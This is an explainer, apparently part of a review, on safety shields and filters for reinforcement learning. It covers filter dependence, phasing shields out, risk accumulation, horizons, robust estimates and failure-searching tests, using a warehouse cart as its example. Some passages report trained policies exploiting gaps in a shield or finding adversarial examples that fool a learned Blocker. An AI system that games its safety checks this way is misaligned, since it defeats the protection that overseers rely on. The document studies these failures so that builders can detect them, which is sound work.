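In the simulated drone, chattering was worst when the researchers added the filter to policies trained without a filter or a penalty. The commands' rate of change was then 16.4, compared with 7.5 after training with the filter at a weight of 1 and 3.0 at a weight of 100. Training without the filter but with a violation penalty of 1 reduced it to 3.2, so most of the improvement didn't require training with the filter.

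Flights with a real Crazyflie support this. The drone flew a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375. The researchers flew each controller five times with the filter on.

| Training | Return | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
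| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

Training with the filter and the smallest weight raised the return by 19% over the first row but left the chattering almost unchanged. The best filter-trained controller earned only 1.4% more than the one trained with a violation penalty, and its commands changed 39% more abruptly. For this task, the main advantage of training with the filter was fewer violations during training.

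Changing the shield can also reduce chattering. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested policies in the simulation with a filter that minimised its corrections over two steps instead of one, chattering fell for every kind of policy.

### Phasing the shield out

A shield can be useful in training even if the finished system won't have one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studied six small gridworlds in which the agent can't see the full state. In one, a rover with only noisy readings of its position and battery has to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in and masks actions that might lead to disaster from any of them.

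In these worlds, an agent that explores at random rarely survives long enough to find the reward. In a maze of hidden traps, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. In another world, unshielded agents learned to sit in a corner out of reach of the patrolling robots, which gave them a reward of −100, while the best policy received 991.

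Carr and colleagues kept the shield on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. They then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability $p$ that they lowered gradually from 1 to 0. These are the violations, averaged over the six worlds:

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
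| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

(The paper labels these as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one, so they must be totals over 5,000 episodes.)

Switching the shield off abruptly led to violations in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. This is to be expected, because masking gives the learner no information about the masked actions. Phasing the shield out worked far better, and the reward stayed close to that of agents that kept the shield.

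The cart shows why a gradual change helps. If its post-posed shield works with probability $p$ and an unshielded collision is worth −100, proposing "forward" near a person is worth

$$5p - 100(1-p) = 5 - 105(1-p)$$

while "brake" is still worth 5. At $p = 0.99$, "forward" is already worth about 1 less. Gradual removal thus acts like an intervention penalty, except that its size depends on the harm the shield would have prevented. Builders don't have to guess a weight for each kind of intervention, but the policy has to cause some of the harm to learn from it.

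The method is suitable only for a simulator, because even 27 collisions are too many in a real warehouse. On real hardware, the builders could use two shields, one that brakes at 1.5 metres and another at 1 metre, and phase out only the first.

Designers also need to decide whether to draw the shield's status once per episode or at every step. Suppose the shield is on with probability $p = 0.9$ and each episode contains ten dangerous moments. One draw per episode leaves 10% of episodes unprotected, while a separate draw at each step leaves at least one dangerous moment unprotected in about 65% of episodes.

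The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". The body of the paper acknowledges that gradual removal "cannot prevent safety violations completely". If the final count also covers 5,000 episodes, the phased-out agents violated the specification about once in 1,000 episodes. For a cart with 100-second episodes, that would be about once every 28 hours of driving. The count is also an average over six worlds, so all the violations could have occurred in one world, at a rate of about six in 1,000 episodes.

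The agents also still depended partly on the shield's model. In the experiment that compares their rewards, the policy kept receiving the model's list of possible states after the shield was removed, so an error in the model could still lead the policy to choose the wrong action.

Carr and colleagues give two good reasons for removing a shield. The shield may be too conservative if the states it forbids are unfortunate but not dangerous. A policy without a shield may also be easier to verify formally, since the analysis doesn't have to include the shield. Neither reason justifies removing an accurate shield that prevents injuries.

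### Whether reliance is a defect

Oh and colleagues recommend building the filter first, training the policy with it and always deploying the two together. On this view, the policy is one part of a controller that always includes the filter, so the policy's behaviour without it doesn't matter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that dependence on the filter is "not a problem if the safety filter is used during evaluation", and they assume throughout that it is.

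*FAITH* (2026) takes the same view and leaves safety out of the policy's reward so that safety can't compete with return. The policy's actions pass through a learned filter during both training and deployment. By the same reasoning, an intervention penalty is an unnecessary distraction, since with a perfect filter the policy can reach the best safe return without one.

Builders who intend to deploy a shield should train with it. The strongest experimental support comes from *Turning Safety into Competence*, in which two simulated four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained and tested with the shield won 76.5% of their games, while four kinds of policy trained without it won between 41% and 54% when it was added for testing. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the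 shield to policies whose training episodes had ended at each violation cut their win rate from 68% to 46% without making them safer.

However, even the policies trained with the filter violated a safety rule in 10% of games, and in 12% of games in the attacker-defender version. Against a human opponent, a real robot had violations in two of ten trials as attacker and one of ten as defender. With an imperfect filter, how often the policy needs correcting matters even if the filter never switches off. Suppose the cart's shield fails to prevent a collision once in 10,000 interventions. The cart will collide every 100 hours on average with a policy that needs 100 interventions an hour, and every 10,000 hours with a policy that needs one.

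The real-drone experiment offers some evidence for this. Its filter allowed for a smaller error in the drone's model than the largest one measured, because the measurements contained many outliers. In simulated training for those flights, with the filter on, the drone violated constraints on 11.9% of steps at a penalty weight of 0.1, 6.3% at a weight of 1 and 2.7% at a weight of 10, though results varied widely between runs. In the first simulation, where the model was much more accurate, the rate stayed at about 0.2% regardless of the weight.

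A shield can also stop working. If the cart runs for 10,000 hours and its shield is down for 0.1% of that time, the policy runs unshielded for 10 hours. In those hours, a policy that steers at people and would hit someone five times an hour causes 50 collisions, compared with 0.01 for a policy that would hit someone once in 1,000 hours. The builders can remove most of this difference by making the cart brake whenever the shield stops responding, but a drone can't stop safely by cutting its motors, because it would fall. Braking also doesn't help if the shield keeps responding with an outdated model, which may happen after a change of load or tyres. Such a change can also make the policy need its shield more often, as happened with Haroon and colleagues' lighter pendulum.

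The last problem is transfer, because a policy copied to another robot needs a filter for that robot, and sometimes there isn't one. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of policies, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. Yang and colleagues removed the filter from their humanoid because the robot has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. On stairs, the training filter also used the distance to the next step, which the real robot couldn't measure because it had no view of the terrain. The robot still climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the filter and its penalty failed to do, but the demonstrations don't give a failure rate.

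A policy's reliance on its shield is acceptable if the builders keep the two together, have a safe response when the shield fails and don't count the policy as a second layer of protection. They still have a reason to use a moderate penalty for interventions. In the simulated drone, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 reduced return only slightly, halved the chattering and left a policy that could usually complete the task if the filter stopped working.

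The choice depends mainly on how the shield can fail, where it can run and what the system does without it:

| Can the shield fail? | Can it run everywhere the policy will? | What happens if it stops? | Suitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely, and the system detects it | Yes | The system stops safely, as a cart can | Keep the shield. Reliance is acceptable, and a moderate penalty reduces chattering. |
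| Yes, sometimes undetected | Yes | The policy carries on alone | Keep the shield, penalise interventions and test the policy with the shield off. |
| Yes | Yes | No safe stop exists, as with a drone in flight | Keep the shield, penalise interventions and add an independent backup controller. |
| It can't protect the deployed system | No, because computing power or sensors are missing | The policy always acts alone | Train with the shield and a penalty, phase the shield out in simulation, and deploy only if the violation rate without it is acceptable. |
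| It mostly fails by blocking safe actions | Yes | Violations are inconvenient but harmless | Phase the shield out, or replace it with a less restrictive one. |

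## Finding dangerous behaviour that the shield allows

A shield that works correctly can still allow a dangerous policy, because its guarantee covers only the specification, the model it relies on and the number of steps it looks ahead. Rewarding speed or reach pushes the policy towards the limit of what the shield allows, as it pushed the shielded Snake agents to attack at close range. If the guarantee has a gap near that limit and exploiting it increases reward, the trained policy will probably exploit it.

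A gap in the shield's specification works like a badly written cost function, so the same two checks apply: a second measure of harm and a plot of the closest distances.

Shields can also go wrong when sensor readings are translated into model states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that computes shields from a simplified model containing only the features that matter for safety. The user writes a function that translates each observation into a state of that model, rounding continuous values where necessary.

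Suppose the cart's builders round distances to the nearest half metre. A person 0.76 metres away then counts as 1 metre away, and the shield does not intervene. If closer passes save time, the cart will learn to pass at 0.76 metres, and a log based on the rounded distances will show no violations. Rounding down prevents this. Builders can find similar errors by translating recorded episodes into the model's states, then checking that every state that was actually unsafe is also unsafe in the model and that the model allows every recorded transition.

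### Risks that add up

A probabilistic shield that checks each action separately ignores the risk already taken. Suppose the cart makes 100 close passes in a shift, each with an independent 1% risk of a collision. A shield with a 1% threshold allows all of them, but the probability of at least one collision is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The builders could lower the threshold to 0.01%, which would keep the total risk of 100 passes at about 1%. But on a shift with only one pass, this would be 100 times stricter than necessary.

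Other shields limit how much an action may multiply the lowest achievable risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that these don't guarantee any safety either. With a limit of 2, for example, a policy that starts from a risk of 0.1% can double it at every step, so failure can be certain after ten allowed steps.

When no available action meets the threshold, TempestPy's pre-shield allows the least risky ones, however risky they are. A cart that has driven into a narrow gap between two people may therefore continue at a 30% risk while the shield works as designed. Builders should log the risk of every executed action and count how often the shield uses this fallback.

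They can also add up the risk that the policy takes. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the same probability after action $a$. The difference between them is the risk that the policy adds by not choosing the safest action. If every run ends either in failure or in a state that is safe for good, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = V(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \bigl(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

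This holds because $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $V$ at the next step, so the intermediate terms cancel. At the end, $V$ is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise. For the 100 passes, the sum is also 63%. Builders can estimate the sum from test episodes in which nothing went wrong, though the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's.

### Limiting the risk of the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk of the whole run directly. Their shield adds a number $q$ to the state, the risk that the policy may still take. At each step, the policy chooses an action and a new allowance $q(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might follow, subject to

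$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s') \le q, \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound, ideally a tight one, on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$. The first condition keeps the average allowance from growing. The second rules out allowances too small for any behaviour to meet. They prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state then stays within the initial allowance, both during and after training. The proof requires a finite model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety.

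This is still an average over runs, so a policy can concentrate the risk in a few of them. Suppose the cart has an allowance of 5% and is about to turn into an aisle that is empty nine times out of ten. It can set its next allowance to 0% for an empty aisle and 50% for a crowded one, because the average is still 5% ($0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$). The shield then lets it take a 50% risk of a collision in the crowd. Builders who find this unacceptable also need to limit the risk of each decision.

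Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can enforce such a limit on the whole run and also leave every compliant policy unchanged. To adapt their example to the cart, suppose it enters aisle 1 or aisle 2 with equal probability, each aisle has a shortcut that always ends in a collision, and the specification allows a collision probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one aisle, whichever it is, complies, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. In either aisle, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. A shield that leaves both compliant policies unchanged therefore also allows the policy that always crashes.

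The shield with allowances gets round this by making the policy divide its risk between the aisles before it knows which one it will enter. This works only for a policy trained to make that division. For arbitrary policies, Heck and colleagues propose several compromises:

- An optimistic shield adds up the risk taken beyond the safest behaviour, and allows only the safest actions once the total passes the threshold. It blocked few actions in their experiments, but its safety guarantee is weak.
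- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything the policy might have done elsewhere. It is safe, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a shield that forbids all avoidable risk.
- An incremental shield starts out strict and adds permissions for particular histories, taken from a log or from the running system, as long as the total stays within the limit. It is safe and much more permissive, but may need a very large number of recorded histories.

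### Danger beyond the horizon

A shield that looks $h$ steps ahead can't block an action for harm that comes after those $h$ steps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests this with a risk threshold of 5%. In one environment, Crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other earns more but may end in an unsafe state. In another, Gravity, the agent earns reward for visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well that can drag it in. The table gives the average reward of the final policies and the probability that an episode is unsafe, over 100 repetitions.

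| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At Crossroads, a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead did not reduce the agent's risk, which was 40.1% with or without it. Most of the danger presumably comes near the end of the road. If the risk were the same at every step and added up to 40% over 100 steps, it would already reach 32% within 75, and the shield would have blocked the road. By the time the shield can detect the danger, the agent can no longer turn back.

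The horizon therefore has to be long enough to cover the last serious consequence of each decision. Builders can check this by doubling the horizon and seeing whether the shield starts to block actions that the trained policy uses. In the other three environments, the horizon made little difference to safety, in one case because episodes ended after 20 steps.

Removing the horizon can make the shield allow every action. If some small risk remains at every step, the probability of eventually failing is 1 whatever the agent does. No action then meets the threshold, and all actions tie for the least risky, so the fallback rule in TempestPy's pre-shield would allow all of them. A cart that runs indefinitely among people therefore needs a finite horizon, such as one shift.

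### Estimated probabilities

These calculations depend on probabilities that builders usually have to estimate. Suppose somebody steps out from behind a certain shelf 5% of the times the cart drives past. If the builders watch 20 passes, there is a 36% chance that they see nobody step out. If they then put the observed frequency of zero into the model, the shield allows the cart to pass the shelf at full speed. If the route is also quicker, training will favour it. A policy trained behind a shield thus tends to end up where the model underestimates the danger, so the errors that affect its safety are larger than the model's average error.

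*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval and computes the shield for the worst probabilities the intervals allow. For the shelf, 20 passes without an incident give an upper limit of 17% on the chance of an incident, at 95% confidence. A whole model needs wider intervals, because they all have to be right at once. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, the upper limit for the shelf rises to 41%, and the builders would have to watch 1,000 passes without an incident to bring it down to about 1%.

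The experiments compared robust shields with shields built on simple frequencies, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a Pacman game. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With small and moderate samples, the frequency-based shields often missed the required level of safety, although their rewards were often high. The robust shields met it but earned less until they had more data. In one Pacman version, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could satisfy the specification.

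Because the samples came from a simulator, the intervals account for chance in the sampling but not for differences between the simulator and the real system. No number of samples can prove that an unobserved transition is impossible, so the method also needs a list of the possible transitions or an assumed minimum probability for each one.

Adaptive probabilistic shielding starts with such a list and estimates the probabilities while the agent learns. The standard version in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates its shield every 1,000 episodes and also assumes the worst case within its probability intervals. In the Gravity environment, the final policies had a 4.0% probability of an unsafe episode, compared with 99.2% for policies trained without a shield. In most of the five environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations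 during training as a shield that used the true probabilities.

Results were worse on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. The final policies had an unsafe-episode probability of 8.3%, above the 5% threshold, and the shield mostly used its fallback rule. The researchers explain that the agent found a mediocre route early and gathered data on it. Less familiar routes had wider intervals and so looked more dangerous, which led the shield to keep the agent on the route it knew. Caution about unknown probabilities can therefore prevent the exploration that would reveal a safer option.

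To counter this, the method chooses a random action on 5% of training steps, even if the shield would block it. This is acceptable in a simulator but not for a cart moving among people. More frequent updates don't reliably help. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the final risk in Gravity from 8.2% to zero but raised it in the aircraft task from 7.0% to 12.9%.

Builders can check a model by comparing its predictions with new data from the states that the trained policy visits most. A model that is accurate on average over the warehouse may still be wrong about the shortcut the cart now takes 50 times a day.

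### Goals without a deadline

Some shields are meant to ensure progress as well as safety. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) use specifications that require an agent to avoid certain states and to reach certain others with probability one, but set no deadline. They note that a shield can't force the agent to visit the goal. It can only keep the agent out of dead ends, and ensuring that the agent eventually reaches the goal requires further assumptions, which they call mild.

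Building these shields requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are, so "eventually" can mean a very long time. For example, if a door has a one-in-a-million chance of opening at each step, a cart that waits in front of it will get through with probability one, but at ten steps per second the average wait is about 28 hours.

Waiting can itself be dangerous, for example if the cart stops in front of a fire exit. It can also increase the cart's reward if the builders penalise interventions and the cart avoids them by standing still. Builders can put a deadline in the specification, such as a 95% probability of clearing an exit within ten seconds. In tests, they should look at the longest times to the goal as well as the average, and count unfinished episodes as failures to arrive.

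### Other agents

Researchers can model another agent as random or as an opponent. Pranger and Könighofer modelled it as an opponent in a small grid where an adversary patrols and the agent must reach a goal without being caught. They designed their shield for the adversary's worst possible moves. Shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal, while unshielded agents kept getting caught and received little reward. The adversary in the example followed a fixed route, so it was weaker than the one the shield was designed for.

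Modelling other agents as random is riskier when they adapt. Warehouse workers, for example, may change their behaviour once they learn that the cart always brakes, and competitors may look for weaknesses on purpose.

The touchdown game between four-legged robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* tests policies against competitors. If the robots collide, the one that was closing faster is at fault and loses. The researchers trained one group of policies with a safety filter and four groups by other methods. They tested those four groups both with and without the filter, which makes eight baselines. These are the results when both robots have the same task:

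| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter on | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | not tested | 76.5% | not tested | 90.0% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

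Adding the filter made PPO-Lagrangian slightly safer than the policies trained with the filter, but it still lost more than half its games. A safety rate alone doesn't measure how easily an opponent can beat a policy.

The researchers measured exploitability, which here is the net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of games) of the strongest opponent they tested against each policy. It was 0.11 for the filter-trained policies and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the baselines. If there were no draws, the strongest opponent won about 56% of its games against the filter-trained policies.

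These figures are lower limits, because the opponents came from a fixed pool of policies trained for general play. An opponent trained to beat one frozen policy might do better. Builders can run that harder test by training an adversary against the finished cart and rewarding it for every collision or emergency stop it causes.

The paper also proves that filter-trained policies can be impossible to exploit, but only if the filters are perfect, the policies have reached an equilibrium and both players keep to safe actions. The filter used was far from perfect, and the theorem doesn't cover opponents that risk a fall to turn more sharply. The pool did include unfiltered, reckless opponents, however, so the low exploitability is some evidence that the policies resist such opponents too.

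### Blockers trained on human decisions

When nobody can write a specification or a model, a neural network can learn from people which actions to block. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of this on three Atari games. A person watched an agent play for about four and a half hours and replaced every action that would have led directly to a catastrophe. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person for the rest of training. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

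They defined a different catastrophe for each game:

- **Pong:** moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agent mastered the game.
- **Space Invaders:** shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. Again there were no catastrophes, and the agent played well.
- **Road Runner:** dying on the first level. Deaths fell from about one in 200 frames without oversight to one in 10,000, but they didn't stop.

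Saunders and colleagues report that in Road Runner the Blocker failed on "adversarial examples found by the agent". An agent can find such examples without intending to. The Blocker learned from the situations that came up during the human's shift, and as the policy changed, the agent reached situations unlike them. Training also penalises the dangerous actions that a blocker catches but not those it misses, so if a missed action earns reward, the policy will choose it more often.

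Saunders and colleagues gave the Pong Blocker a stronger test by connecting it to an agent that had previously earned reward for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker still stopped every attempt to enter. This is good evidence that it works in Pong, where the forbidden zone is easy to recognise, but the dangers in Road Runner were more varied.

Blocking also worked better than penalties alone, since agents that received large penalties without blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot how bad catastrophes were and had to cause more of them to relearn it. The main obstacle to blocking was human time, as other Atari games would have needed years of supervision. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the human back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour changes.

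Later work can replace some of the human examples with an adversary. The filter in the touchdown game trained against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. This produces difficult examples without years of human labour, although someone still has to define failure. Some errors remained, but the violation rates aren't comparable with those in Pong because the touchdown game is much harder.

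### Searching for failures

Random test episodes mostly repeat ordinary situations and easily miss rare failures. Builders can find these failures sooner by searching for them. For the cart, an optimiser could vary where people stand, when they start walking and how fast the cart approaches to find the combination that brings the cart closest to someone. The optimiser needs a graded score, such as the closest distance or the highest impact speed, because a yes-or-no collision result can't guide the search until it finds the first collision.

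The search should also target the gaps in the particular shield: states where the fallback rule applies, episodes longer than the horizon, probabilities at the edge of their intervals, and people who behave in ways the model leaves out. Builders can also make the cart itself adversarial, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong, by putting a policy that seeks collisions behind the same shield. If that policy causes a collision, the shield has a gap, whether or not the ordinary policy exploits it.

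A search can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. To estimate the rate, builders can sample dangerous conditions more heavily and then correct for how common they are. Suppose crowded crossings occur in 1% of episodes, and 20 of 1,000 simulated crowded episodes end in a collision. The estimated rate of crowd collisions is then $0.02 \times 0.01$, or one in 5,000 episodes. If the builders had instead run 1,000 episodes with crowds at their usual frequency, they would have had an 82% chance of seeing no crowd collisions.

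Random tests are still useful for putting an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence makes this probability equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. The intervals used for robust shields give 3.6% because they are two-sided, leaving a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. Lowering the limit to one failure in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

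Small tests are therefore weak evidence of safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured the safety of their robust shields on 15 episodes at a time. Even a perfect score is then consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%, so the case for those shields depends on the proof and its assumptions. In the touchdown trials against a human, the robot trained with CPO had no violations in ten games as defender, which is consistent with a rate as high as 26%. It also never stopped the attacker, because it moved across the field without challenging them.

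The limit applies only if the test episodes resemble deployment and the builders haven't used them to choose the policy. Suppose they train ten policies, each with a true failure rate of 3%, and test each one for 100 episodes. There is a 39% chance that at least one of them has no failures. If the builders install that policy, they will report a limit of 3% based on a test it passed by luck. They need to test it again on new episodes, and again after every change to the policy, the shield or the warehouse.
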